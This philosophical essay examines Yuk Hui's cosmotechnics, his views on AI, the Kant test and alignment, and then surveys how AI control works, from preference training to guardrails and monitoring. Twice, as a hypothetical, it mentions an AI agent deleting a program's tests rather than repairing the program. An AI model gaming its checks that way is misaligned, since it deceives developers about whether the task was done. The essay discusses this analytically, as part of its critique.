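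Hui traces the rupture to the reforms that followed the Opium Wars of 1839–42 and 1856–60. According to Columbia University's *From Reform to Revolution, 1842 to 1911*, the scholar Wei Yuan drew up a plan in 1842 that included building ships and "learning the superior techniques of the barbarians". A later reformer, Feng Guifen, quoted by the historian Mitchell, thought this was the only correct sentence Wei had written. Reformers came to describe the policy as Chinese learning for the essence (*ti*) and Western learning for use (*yong*). Hui told Lovink (2017), in *Philosophy of Technology in China*, that this attempt to import machines as mere instruments was "far too Cartesian", because it separated Chinese thought from machines as Descartes separated mind from body.

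Yan Fu, a translator of Western political thought, made a similar objection in 1902. He wrote that essence and use belong to the same thing. An ox has an ox's body and carries loads, a horse has a horse's body and covers distances, and nobody has heard of an ox's body with a horse's use. This supports Hui's argument, since it shows that someone could find the mistake using Chinese concepts. But it doesn't show that the mistake caused the failure. Japanese reformers had nearly the same slogan, "Japanese spirit, Western techniques", and Japan defeated China in 1895.

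Qi and Dao separated completely under Communism. Hui told Lovink that this happened because the Party adopted Friedrich Engels's *Dialectics of Nature* as its view of science, and Engels had made the tool central to how apes became human. Until the 1990s, philosophy of technology in China was treated as part of the dialectics of nature rather than as its own field. Since Engels assumed a universal concept of technology, his followers had no reason to ask about a Chinese one. Hui describes the Cultural Revolution as an extreme westernisation.

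Lovink wondered whether China had still protected itself by copying Western products without letting Western values stick, as if its culture had a Teflon coating. Hui thinks it is dangerous to imagine such a coating because doing so repeats the reformers' error. He points to another Chinese way of copying, in which students of painting and calligraphy copy celebrated artists until the movements become automatic, and some eventually develop their own style.

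### Mountain and water

Painting is also Hui's second case. In *Art and Cosmotechnics* he writes at length about *shanshui* ("mountain and water"), the Chinese tradition of landscape painting. Guo Xi, one of the painters he discusses, made the most famous example, *Early Spring*, in 1072. On a tall silk scroll, a mountain rises through mist with streams running down it, and the few travellers and boatmen are so small that they take a while to find. In a review of the book, Zoppis (2024) explains that the mountain stands for hardness (yang) and the water for softness (yin), and that the two are always present together.

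Hui uses these paintings to describe a Daoist logic. Greek tragedy, he told e-flux, begins with a contradiction that nobody can reconcile. For example, the law of the family obliges Antigone to bury her brother, but the law of the city forbids it. Daoist thinkers also begin with opposites, such as being and nothing, or movement and tranquillity, but they treat them as continuous, so that thought can move back and forth between them. Hui calls this movement *xuan*, a word for what is dark or mysterious, from the opening of the *Laozi*. Similarly, as Zoppis reports, Hui thinks that a painter manages a flow of energy, stroke and force rather than imposing a form on inert matter, and so learns to react to whatever happens. Pao Ding does much the same when he slows down at a difficult joint.

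Unlike the butcher's story, these paintings also give people a place in something larger. In *Early Spring*, the human figures and their boats belong to the mountain's world, and on Hui's account a viewer who looks long enough no longer faces the picture as an object. He hopes that art of this kind could contribute to "reframing the enframing", or setting modern technology back within a wider reality. Zoppis thinks this gives philosophers useful concepts for revising Western knowledge. We learn less from it about technics outside art, because people who build bridges need not see them as a painter does who places a tiny bridge beneath a huge mountain.

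### Pines and elephants

Mark Elvin, who knew the Chinese poetry of nature well, concluded in *The Retreat of the Elephants* (2004) that ideas about nature explain little of what happened to China's land. Some four thousand years ago wild elephants lived as far north as the region of Beijing. Today a few survive near the border with Myanmar, and Elvin thinks they retreated mainly because farmers cleared the forests. The state also built dykes, canals and sea walls on a scale that committed later generations to endless maintenance. Guo Xi painted *Early Spring* for the Song court while its chief minister, Wang Anshi, was promoting irrigation and river works throughout the empire. Even the painters' ink used up forests. Edward Schafer, a historian of the Tang, wrote that ink-makers had burnt the old pines of Shandong for soot before the dynasty began, and that its many officials used so much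 ink that the Taihang mountains were being stripped too.

Hui could reply that his thinkers kept calling for the unity of Qi and Dao because it was missing. He says that many ancient ways of thinking are full of misconceptions, and that nobody can simply go back to the old metaphysics. That reply is enough for someone who wants to invent a new cosmotechnics. But Hui also told Gardels that the unity of Dao and Qi "motivated and constrained" the development of technology in China, while the West made tools to overcome nature. This is a claim about what people did, and Elvin's evidence counts heavily against it.

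### Essentialism and the uses of tradition

Contrasts between Chinese harmony and Western conquest can also be criticized as essentialist, meaning that they give each culture a fixed nature. The reviewer in the Los Angeles Review of Books finds that Hui's phrasing is sometimes essentialist. For instance, Hui writes that each culture has its own cosmology, which comes from its geography and its people's imagination, and he suggests treating Europe and the United States as one entity in art and philosophy.

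Hui answers that concepts exist only in relation to other concepts and change over time. He says the essentialists are the sinologists who treat concepts as static categories. His own history does trace how concepts change, and a foreign religion plays a large part in it. Zoppis adds that Hui takes his idea of locality from the Japanese philosopher Kitarō Nishida, for whom a place depends on exchange with its surroundings.

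Hui grants that his generalisations have exceptions, but some of these exceptions are large. The Mohists, rivals of the early Confucians, specialised in defending besieged cities and wrote on geometry and optics. Confucians and Daoists also disagreed about heaven. Mencius thought heaven favours human goodness, but in the *Laozi* heaven and earth treat all things as straw dogs, the effigies that people threw away after a sacrifice. A cosmotechnics based on Mencius would differ from one based on the *Laozi*, and Hui gives no rule for choosing between them.

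A government might choose for Hui which version of Chinese tradition to use. In *The Future of the Past*, Zhang describes Chinese thinkers competing over the country's tradition. One scholar offers *tianxia*, "all under heaven", as a world system to replace the Western one. Zhang writes that the Communist Party also draws on Confucianism, because its own ideology has weakened.

Hui wrote in 2017 that he does not want to turn tradition into a fixed substance, as René Guénon and Aleksandr Dugin do. Guénon (1886–1951) was a French writer who thought that the modern world had betrayed a primordial wisdom. Dugin is a Russian ideologue who wants a Eurasian civilisation to stand against the liberal West. Hui says that, unlike them, he accepts modern technology and looks for different futures for it. When Lovink pointed out that Putin and the Chinese leadership also speak of a polycentric world,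 Hui answered that one can start from differences and work towards what cultures share. He criticised the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk for picturing the world as foam, because the bubbles need membranes between them, which in politics are borders. He also warns against the example of Keiji Nishitani and the Kyoto School, who wanted to overcome Western modernity and whose thinking led to a proposal for total war, which Hui calls "metaphysical fascism".

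These disclaimers make Hui's intentions clear, but they would not stop a government from dismissing foreign criticism of its technology by claiming that the criticism rests on another cosmology. Hui also offers no test for who may speak for a culture.

Sinofuturism presents a related problem. The artist Lawrence Lek, who described it as "science fiction that already exists", made a 2016 video essay that turns clichés about China, such as copying, gaming and endless work, into an ironic vision of the future. The Los Angeles Review of Books describes Sinofuturism more darkly, as an attempt to replace the universalism of the West with China's own hegemony. Hui opposes it because he wants a politics that does more than replace the United States with China or Russia.

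### Gene-edited babies and surveillance

Gardels told Hui that, for now, the main manifestations of a Chinese cosmotechnics seem to be "CRISPR babies and the surveillance state". In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A court in Shenzhen later sent him to prison.

Hui replied that cosmotechnics is not purely a technical activity for conquering nature. A better 5G network, or a better algorithm for China's social credit system, which rewards and penalises firms and people according to their trustworthiness, would only add to a culture with a single technology. He asks whether a cosmotechnics rooted in Chinese thought could provide a new framework for what the West calls scientific progress. Some people joke that he must mean Daoist robots. He finds the idea exotic too, but takes it as an invitation to consider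 how non-European thought could change the direction of technology.

This reply is consistent with his theory, but it makes the theory hard to test. If Chinese medicine counts as Chinese cosmotechnics and the cameras count as Western technology, no Chinese invention can count against it. Social credit is an awkward case because its planners, in their 2014 outline, spoke of promoting sincerity and traditional virtues. The government was using technical means to support a moral order that it described in Chinese terms. Hui's best answer would be that the system has no cosmic order to go with the moral one. Under the old doctrine of resonance, an emperor had to take floods and eclipses as possible reproaches, whereas the officials who run the social credit system answer to nothing of that kind.

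## What does Hui say about AI and alignment?

Hui, an engineer by training, has long complained that critics of AI attack a kind of machine that engineers left behind decades ago. People who object that a computer only follows rules are usually picturing something like a clock. In *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019), Hui set out to replace that picture with a different account of machines, and his later views on ChatGPT, alignment and whether a machine could be moral depend on that account.

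### From the clock to the loop

Hui calls the newer kind of machine recursive. In *Cybernetics for the Twenty-First Century*, he told Lovink that recursivity is a general term for looping in which each turn differs from the last, as in a spiral. Programmers use a stricter form. To count the files on a disk, a program can count those in one folder and then apply itself to every folder inside it, so a few lines of code can handle any disk. That so little code was enough fascinated Hui as a student, and he calls recursion the true spirit of automation. Feedback is a looser form of recursion. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature and runs the boiler depending on how far that is from the target.

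Hui pairs recursivity with contingency, meaning anything that happens but didn't have to, such as a fault or a gust of wind. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* (2026) summarizes an interview he gave to *Filosofie Magazine* in July, in which he contrasts a clock, which stops when a single gear is missing, with a spider that loses two legs, regains its balance and walks on. He thinks machines with feedback are more like the spider, because they use disturbances to correct themselves. A machine-learning system even needs irregular examples to improve. Hui therefore says that computers, smartphones and domestic robots are "becoming organic", but he doesn't mean that they are becoming human. He told the magazine that flesh and blood would be more of a limitation for them than an added value.

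The comparison goes back to Kant's *Critique of Judgment* (1790), which Hui treats as the best-known break with the mechanical view of the world. But Kant required more of an organism than recovery from damage. He wrote that the parts of a tree make and maintain one another, whereas one part of a watch moves another without producing it. Hui is right about how these machines deal with disturbance, but calling them "organic" also implies that they produce their own parts, and a model that learns from its errors doesn't make its own processors.

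Hui is critical of organic thinking. He told Lovink that it has a "totalizing tendency", and he sees engineers building it into systems from social credit to "superintelligence". Presumably he worries that a system that learns from every accident, unlike a clock, can use everything that happens around it. In 2019 his answer was technodiversity, which, in a phrase of his that appears in *Lyotard’s Brain and/or the Mathematical Universe*, "sets limit to any single all-encompassing system". As a practical case, he asked Lovink whether Huawei, the Chinese company that had just lost out in the struggle between the United States and China, would now develop its own operating system or only another version of Android "coded in Chinese".

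### Searle's room and Minsky's concession

Hui's picture of the machine led him to reject two well-known arguments against AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus drew on Heidegger to argue that human intelligence depends on having a body and being at home in a situation, neither of which programmers can write down as rules. In *On the Limit of Artificial Intelligence*, Hui (2021) recasts Dreyfus's debate with Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as an opposition between mechanism and organism to expose the limit of Dreyfus's critique. The limit is presumably that a critic who contrasts the organic human with the mechanical computer has little left to say once computers are no longer mechanical.

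Hui looks for the limit of AI in the concept of intelligence. Minsky had conceded that researchers share no accepted theory of intelligence, and that AI models it in only one of the possible ways. Hui accepts this and proposes to broaden the concept by relating technodiversity to noodiversity, the variety of ways of thinking (from the Greek *nous*, mind). He turns to Mou Zongsan's account of intellectual intuition, in which someone who feels alarm at seeing a child about to fall into a well has understood something without analysing it. If that is a kind of intelligence, faster computers won't bring AI any closer to it. This is one of the few places where Hui applies Chinese thought directly to AI, though it addresses what people mean by intelligence and gives engineers nothing to build.

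Hui (2023), in *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, responds to John Searle's Chinese Room argument. In 1980 Searle imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for manipulating Chinese characters so well that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, although he doesn't understand a word. He concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either. Hui argues that the room works like an eighteenth-century automaton, in which one cause leads to one effect, and that Searle ignores the recursive calculation of today's machines.

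This answer fails because, as Hui himself mentions, Kurt Gödel's recursive functions are equivalent to the Turing machine, the simple step-by-step device with which Alan Turing defined computation. A patient clerk with a rule book and enough paper can therefore work through any recursive program, so Searle could follow instructions full of loops and still not know Chinese.

Hui does better when he borrows from the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who argues that a machine's symbols can be about something even if the machine doesn't mean it as a human speaker would. On that view, it is a mistake to judge ChatGPT by whether it understands Chinese as people in Beijing do. Hui is also careful not to overstate how far machines have come, calling their reflection preliminary and purely formal, and therefore insufficient for dealing with content.

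### ChatGPT and the end of the world

Hui thinks that people who see AI as the end of the world or the birth of a god are no longer looking at what is new about it. Hans Blumenberg made a similar objection to the philosopher Karl Löwith. In 1949 Löwith argued that modern ideas of progress are a secular version of biblical eschatology, the doctrine of the last things, with history still heading for a final goal. Blumenberg objected that this left the modern age with nothing of its own.

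In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. Hui proposed that June that people should instead "suspend the anthropomorphic stereotyping of machines", meaning the habit of treating a machine as an imitation human. This habit leads engineers to try to prove that a program can do the work of Bach or Picasso, and everyone else to ask which jobs are safe. Following Simondon, Hui explains the panic by a real change in people's position relative to machines. Artisans stood at the centre of the workshop and made up for the simplicity of their tools with body and skill. An information machine does much of the organising itself, and people who still believe that they occupy the centre are constantly frustrated.

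Hui points out that AI still depends on cheap labour in developing countries, where workers tell the system whether it has recognised a face or answered a question correctly. He blames Marxist critics for overlooking these workers when complaining that automation hasn't gone far enough.

Hui ends with three premises for a better relation:

- People should treat machines as prostheses, extensions that realise their users' potential, and not as competitors.
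- They should understand present technology well enough to integrate it with diverse ways of living, so that biodiversity, noodiversity and technodiversity all survive.
- They should give up the apocalyptic view of history, which would leave them free to try out ethical ways of living with machines.

Hui is persuasive when he criticises the fantasy that machines will replace humans, but much less so when he discusses the danger of AI. He points out that the fear of AI resembles an old religious story, but a fear can do so and still be justified. He offers little else except the observation that few people now fear that cars or aeroplanes will slip out of control. The worry about control also doesn't depend on the anthropomorphism he attacks. An AI agent needn't be like a person to delete a program's tests instead of repairing the program, since deleting them only has to be a short route to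 the goal its developers set.

### Cartesian, Humean and Kantian machines

Hui (2026), in *Kant Machine*, organises his account of AI around three questions: what could count as an intelligent machine, whether machines can be moral, and whether there is an algorithm for perpetual peace. He approaches intelligence through the dispute Kant inherited between rationalists such as Descartes, who derived knowledge from principles, and empiricists such as David Hume, who derived it from experience. Hui sees a type of machine in each position. For example, a programmer who writes a junk mail filter with a rule against any message from a stranger that mentions a lottery has built a Cartesian machine, as the researchers behind the symbolic AI of the 1950s did. A programmer whose filter learns from thousands of examples which words tend to occur in junk mail has built a Humean one. A Cartesian machine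 is limited to its rules. 421's *The Philosophy Behind Artificial Intelligence*, which explains this part of the book, adds that a Humean machine can't predict anything its data haven't prepared it for.

Kant thought that neither rationalism nor empiricism could explain even a simple judgment like "the sun warms the stone". Observation shows only that the stone gets warm after the sun has shone on it. The mind supplies the concept of cause, but that concept is useless until there is something to observe. Hui concludes, in a sentence the essayist quotes, that intelligence "is neither rational nor empirical; it is transcendental", which is Kant's word for what concerns the conditions that make experience possible.

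Hui connects this to machines through Kant's *Critique of Judgment*. Kant distinguishes determinative judgment, which applies a rule one already has, from reflective judgment, which starts with a particular case and looks for the rule. A botanist uses determinative judgment to identify a daisy, and reflective judgment when a plant fits no known genus. A machine with feedback also starts from particular results and adjusts itself to them. Simondon had already remarked that Kant could only have dealt with cybernetics in this book, and Hui builds on that remark.

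In *The Thinking Machine*, a response to the book, Alex Taek-Gwang Lee (2026) objects to this history at several points. Lee traces the artificial neural network to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. Their neuron either fires or doesn't. It computes "and" if it needs two active inputs to fire, and "or" if one is enough. The ancestor of Hui's Humean machine was therefore a logical device. Lee adds that a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, does not belong wholly to either type. Engineers fix its structure, how it splits text and its goal before it sees any data, and statistical learning takes place only within those limits.

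This could be seen as support for Hui, since Kant described roughly this combination of form supplied in advance and material from experience. Lee calls it a more genuinely Kantian view of the network. But Kant believed human experience was impossible without his categories, whereas engineers choose an architecture and can replace it.

Lee's main complaint is that Hui runs together several kinds of loop, which have in common only that something returns to the place it came from:

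| Kind of loop | What comes back | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive function | Its own result for a simpler case | The definition |
| Recurrent network | Its earlier state | The connections, while it runs |
| Feedback device | A measurement of its output | The target |
| Training by gradient descent | The error on the latest examples | The measure of error |
| Text generation | The words produced so far | The model's parameters |

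Training shows most clearly why this matters. A model has many adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, and a function L that measures how wrong its outputs are. Each step of gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size. This moves the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. After millions of steps the model may write fluent Chinese, but the procedure has not changed L and cannot show whether L was worth reducing. Lee therefore concludes that a loop can run forever without making an outside standard the system's own.

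### The Kant test

In 1950 Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines think with a test of whether a judge, exchanging written messages, could tell a machine from a human being. A moral Turing test is the same game with moral questions. Hui thinks that passing it would prove nothing, and he proposes what he calls the Kant test, a test of whether the machine is capable of being moral. Roome (2026), in *Book Review*, quotes him as saying that "we should consider the Kantian Moral Test as the only veritable test".

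Kant's example of a shopkeeper shows why imitation isn't enough. The shopkeeper charges a child the same price as everyone else. He may do this because it is right or because a reputation for honesty is good for business, and a customer can't tell which. For Kant, the act has moral worth only if he does it because it is right. He must also be autonomous, meaning that his own reason gives him the law he follows. Someone who takes the law from elsewhere is heteronomous, however well he behaves. Hui told *Filosofie Magazine* that a machine by definition cannot be autonomous in this sense, because it always follows rules that someone else has imposed.

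Hui's broader theory of the mind supports the same conclusion. According to the publisher's description of *Kant Machine*, machines share only one of the mind's faculties, cognition, and lack feeling and desire. Kant placed the will in the faculty of desire and thought people experience the moral law through the feeling of respect. So a system with only cognition could state the moral law correctly but could not will it.

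Kant's categorical imperative tells people to act only on principles that they could want everyone to follow. Borrowing money on a false promise to repay fails this test, because nobody would believe such promises if everyone made them. A programmer might well be able to write a program that carries out this check. Lee argues that the program hasn't given itself the criterion, so the criterion's authority still comes from the programmer. He recalls Kant's remark about a turnspit, a clockwork device that turns roasting meat by itself once wound up. Kant thought that a mind would be no freer than the turnspit if earlier states determined all its thoughts, and he called such a mind an *automaton spirituale*. Lee thinks the term fits a language model.

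Lee criticizes Hui for moving too quickly from complexity to reflection and autonomy. But the two seem to agree on autonomy, since Hui denies outright that machines have it. The reviewer David Roome, who takes a theological approach, also reads Hui as reducing confidence in moral machines. Lee's criticism does hold for the vocabulary Hui carried over from 2019. Calling feedback "reflective" and machines "organic" leads readers to expect that freedom is the next stage, and Hui then has to tell them it isn't.

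Worse, nobody can administer the Kant test. Kant admitted that experience never shows with certainty that anyone has acted from duty alone, since hidden self-interest may always have been at work, so human beings can't demonstrably pass the test either. He attributes freedom to them because they can't deliberate without presupposing it. A Kantian who refuses to extend that presupposition to a machine is relying on knowledge of how the machine came about, but people also get their first rules from parents and teachers. Hui needs Kant's claim that reason can rise above such causes, and readers who reject that claim will find that his conclusion follows from a definition they don't share.

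Roome has a different reservation. He calls the book one of the sharpest available diagnostics of computation's limits, but he finds its account of moral life "formal and solitary". In Hui's account, moral reasoning happens almost entirely inside one rational mind, whereas people form their judgment slowly, with others and under the pressure of real situations. Roome worries less about a machine becoming conscious than about an overburdened person, such as a chaplain or a teacher, who hands difficult moral decisions to a fluent system and so never learns to make them.

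This description fits Kant's moral theory fairly well, but it is an odd one for Hui, who wrote at length about ritual vessels and the people who learned how to live by using them together. It also doesn't quite fit his other recent work. In *The University Within the Limits of Automated Knowledge*, an essay published two months after the book, Hui (2026) describes the university as a place where individuals take part in the life of the spirit through collective learning and discussion.

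### Is alignment the wrong question?

Hui devotes a section of *Kant Machine* to alignment and moral norms. In the July interview, he called the question of how to make AI follow human norms the wrong one. Norms differ between cultures and even within a country, he argued, so there is no one set of human norms for AI to follow. He also argued that a machine that follows norms is only obeying, not judging. From this he infers that people can't outsource judgment, whether to weapons that select targets or to chatbots that tell users what they want to hear.

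People do disagree about norms, and Lee, who criticises Hui on much else, agrees with him that alignment can't be a neutral encoding of values that everybody shares. But this doesn't make alignment the wrong question, because developers can align a model in a divided society as long as somebody has decided whose intentions count. Hui's point implies that this decision is political. Lee explains that alignment concerns the procedures for negotiating norms and the accountability of the institutions behind AI. He adds that appealing to the values of a nation or culture can hide the divisions within it.

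Hui's remark about obedience counts against the hope that a sufficiently aligned machine would be morally good, so that people could leave hard cases to it. Most people who work on alignment have the more modest hope of a system that reliably does what it should, even if its motives are no better than those of a shopkeeper who is honest only because it is profitable.

The claim that a machine always follows rules imposed by someone else is also ambiguous. It is true in Kant's sense, since the model didn't legislate for itself, but it doesn't follow that the model will do what that person wanted. The agent that deletes the tests is as heteronomous as the turnspit, yet it has done something nobody intended. Much of the work on alignment deals with exactly this case, and the distinction between autonomy and heteronomy can't help with it, because obedient and wayward systems are both heteronomous.

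Hui also compares machines with slaves, a comparison that goes back to Aristotle, who called the slave a living tool and remarked that masters would need no slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. Applied to alignment, it suggests that people want from AI what masters wanted from slaves, intelligent work from something with no will of its own, and it makes talk of control sound less innocent. Lee objects that the comparison credits machines with too much. Slavery is wrong because the master prevents the slave from living by his own decisions. If a machine can't give itself a law, as Hui holds, then setting its goals doesn't wrong it. Lee would rather ask who has the power to set them. His objection seems right about the machine, but the comparison may still reveal something about the master. Slaveholders got used to being obeyed, and people can pick up the same habit from using a machine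 that feels nothing.

Hui's March 2026 essay is more helpful on what he would like in place of alignment. He grants that universities and knowledge will change with AI, and that competing with machines would be as foolish as racing a car on foot. He asks people to understand the limits of language models' reasoning, which rests on probability and data, and then to use the models for ends beyond those limits. The ends he offers are Aristotle's *eudaimonia*, a flourishing life, and Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's related idea of capability, what a person is really free to do and be. AI becomes "artificial stupidity" when companies and governments use it mainly to predict behaviour, sell things or watch people. He also notes that sensors and interfaces make people adapt to databases and ready-made rules, so people need strategies for adopting these tools for their own purposes. Alignment in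 the usual sense covers what the system does with its instructions, but not how people adapt to the system.

### The peace machine

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant proposed that states with republican constitutions form a federation and grant foreign visitors a right to hospitality. Hui asks whether there could be an algorithm for perpetual peace. According to Roome, he answers that code can't settle political life, in which rival claims to universality collide and no program can arbitrate between them. Hui writes, "We have to reaffirm with Kant: conflicts are necessary, but wars are not unavoidable".

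According to Lee, Hui rejects the fantasy of a planetary superintelligence that calculates peace from above. He uses the term "peace machine" for a recursive process in which states return to their principles and revise them through conflict, negotiation, law and trade. Lee finds this the more persuasive part of the book, but points out that Hui doesn't specify what a computer scientist would expect of an algorithm: the system's possible states, the rules for moving between them, and a test for when the process has succeeded. "Algorithm" is a philosophical diagram here. Political order may have to return to its principles repeatedly, but that would not make history a computation.

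Hui worries that the race for AI threatens peace. He told *Filosofie Magazine* about a 1914 address in which the French philosopher Henri Bergson said that Germany had changed from a land of poetry into a land of machines without gaining the inner maturity to match, and so had gone to war. Hui sees a parallel in 2017, when Silicon Valley and China both stepped up their ambitions in AI and Vladimir Putin said that whoever controls AI will control the world. He had already discussed the politics of states and technology at greater length in *Machine and Sovereignty*. Bergson, whose country was at war with Germany, wasn't the most impartial witness, but the comparison explains why Hui distrusts even obedient AI.

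### What happened to technodiversity?

On 30 June 2026 the research institute ICI Berlin held a symposium on Hui's work, organised by Franco Costantini and José Antonio Magalhães. Its programme, *Intelligence and Technodiversity* (2026), notes that although Hui's latest book is about AI, "it does not mention cosmotechnics or technodiversity". The organisers say this leaves the relation between intelligence and different cosmologies open to interpretation, and they made that relation the subject of the day. In their view, AI is moving away from technodiversity because a few companies in a few places dominate it, and these companies waver between a capitalist cosmotechnics and new techno-theological eschatologies. They ask whether such centralisation is a technical necessity or a strategy for concentrating power. Two of the speakers, Lou Manuel Arsenault and Penny Yiou Peng, discussed Mesoamerican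 and Chinese thought. Hui's own part was an evening conversation with Magalhães titled "Cosmotechnics and Machine Intelligence".

Hui is silent on this only in the book. He had told Gardels that AI was one reason to re-examine the diversity of cosmotechnics, and he made the same connection in 2019, 2021 and 2023. One could therefore read *Kant Machine* as the European half of a larger argument, in which he works out what Descartes, Hume and Kant can say about machines before he turns to other thinkers.

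Kant is hard to fit into Hui's argument against alignment. Hui argues from the fact that norms differ, which would not have troubled Kant, whose moral law holds for every rational being. Hui then proposes a single "veritable" test of morality, taken from Kant. A follower of Mencius might instead ask whether the machine would be alarmed at the sight of a child about to fall into a well. By the standards of Hui's 2016 book, the Kantian test belongs to one cosmotechnics among several.

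The last chapter may offer material for a reply. There Hui reinterprets Kant's concept of the universal through the antinomy of judgment, which opposes the principle that mechanical laws explain everything in nature to the principle that they don't. Kant reconciles the two by treating both as guides for inquiry. A universal morality could likewise be something people look for from different starting points, as a botanist looks for a genus, rather than a law that one of them already has. This would connect *Kant Machine* to technodiversity, but it is a reader's interpretation rather than Hui's own argument, and Hui would still have to withdraw the word "only" from his remark about the test.

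Hui plans to bring technodiversity and AI together in a research project, "Technodiversity: A new lens on AI". The Dutch Research Council is funding it with a Vici grant of up to 1.5 million euros, one of 39 in the 2025 round according to Erasmus Magazine's *Two Vici grants for researchers ESE and ESPhil*. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Professor Yuk Hui Awarded NWO Vici Grant* outlines the project's three parts. Hui will reconstruct the history of AI as a history of ideas about knowledge. He will also develop a critique of the economics of automation, asking how AI differs from nineteenth-century industrial machines. In the part on technodiversity, he wants to reconsider AI outside the framework of Western thought, and he argues that it doesn't have to follow a single, standardised path. The university says the project should open up other ways of conceptualising AI and help people in different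 places adopt it on their own terms, but its outline doesn't identify any particular tradition or any system that anyone intends to build.

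## Do today's ways of controlling AI follow one logic?

Hui wants AI to leave its single, standardised path, but he doesn't spell out what is uniform about it. The most plausible answer is the assumption that people everywhere should set an AI system's goals, monitor it and correct it from outside. If this is the one logic of AI control, we would expect developers in different countries to use much the same methods, and perhaps their models to give much the same answers. Whether the developers all want control for the same reason is a separate question.

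### From raw text to a monitored product

A language model begins with random parameters. During pre-training, engineers run trillions of words of web pages, books and program code through it and adjust the parameters so that it predicts each next word better. The error for each word is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that followed. If the text reads "the sun warms the stone", the error for "stone" is about 0.7 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01.

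Pre-training fits well with Heidegger's idea of standing-reserve, in which things are treated as stock for use, although here the stock is mainly text. Hölderlin's hymn on the Rhine counts as much as a sales catalogue of the same length, unless a filter discards one of them. Heidegger saw the Rhine as built into the power station, and engineers build the hymn into the model in the same sense.

A pre-trained model only continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In the step that usually follows, which OpenAI described in 2022, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) should match the share of people who prefer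 A. The developers then adjust the language model to raise its average score minus a penalty for drifting from its earlier behaviour, weighted by a number β.

This step can make a model give the majority's preferred answer almost every time, even when the majority is modest. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B, and the model originally gave each equally often. The scores then differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. If β is 0.1, the model that does best on the developers' measure gives answer A about 98 per cent of the time. Real training doesn't quite reach this optimum, but it pushes the model in that direction.

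Also in 2022, Anthropic replaced many of the human comparisons with written principles. In its method, Constitutional AI, the model criticises and rewrites its own answers using these principles, and a model then judges which of two answers is less harmful. Outsiders can read and dispute the principles, which they can't do with a table of scores. But in both methods, developers treat the model as something to optimise, and what it does matters only for its score.

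The remaining steps are more mixed. Before release, developers use benchmarks in mathematics or programming to measure how much the model can do, much as engineers measure a river's flow before they build a dam. They also test for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to build a weapon, to see whether they should restrict or withhold the model. Doing either leaves some of its capacity unused. After release, guardrails (filters on what users type and what the model returns) catch some failures, which developers use for further training. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) groups fine-tuning, preference training and guardrails as means to a single end, a model that keeps to its limits however a user phrases a request. Monitoring also doesn't quite fit the idea of standing-reserve. Heidegger's airliner only had to be ready, whereas people who monitor an AI agent also ask what it might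 do that nobody ordered.

### One procedure in three places

American, Chinese and European developers have published variants of this procedure, and they borrow from one another. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had used Anthropic's constitutional approach for open-ended questions while developing its V3 model, with the model's own votes as feedback. Earlier that year DeepSeek had published GRPO, a method in which the model answers one question several times and the training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. The French company Mistral used a modified version of GRPO for Magistral, its 2025 reasoning model. Companies choose what to publish and usually leave out the exact data and the full instructions to raters, so there may be differences that outsiders can't see. But the published evidence fits the premise of a single method well.

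China's rules for public AI services follow the same order as the engineers' work. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers to use lawful training data and to improve its accuracy and diversity. Providers must give the people who label data clear rules, train them and spot-check their work. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. When providers discover illegal content, they must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. They must also explain their data sources and labelling rules to inspectors on request. The rules exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public.

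The difference lies in the values. Article 4 tells providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites people to overturn the socialist system or that harms the nation's image. It also forbids discrimination and protects privacy. An earlier version of the technical requirements, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has sections on a keyword library and on banks of test questions, including questions about refusing to answer. A national standard on the subject, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's analysts write in the introduction to their English version, CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), that it is unclear how far the stricter measures can be enforced. Registration, at least, is routine, and CEIAS,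 a Central European institute for Asian studies, counted 611 registered services by November 2025.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, measured what may be the effect of these rules. They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, a hundred times each. Asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, and the others at most 2.8 per cent. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. The gap in refusals was much smaller for less sensitive questions, so weaker technology alone doesn't explain it. Asking in English lowered refusals, but by less than the difference between Chinese and foreign models, so Chinese-language training data can't fully explain the gap either. Among the Chinese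 models, ChatGLM refused least, and the version tested was from before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu say their data can't prove that the rules caused the refusals.

These refusals look more like one procedure with local values put into it than like a second logic. This resembles the nineteenth-century reformers' formula of essence and use. If Hui is right about why that formula failed, a list of socialist values attached to a standard training procedure doesn't amount to a Chinese cosmotechnics.

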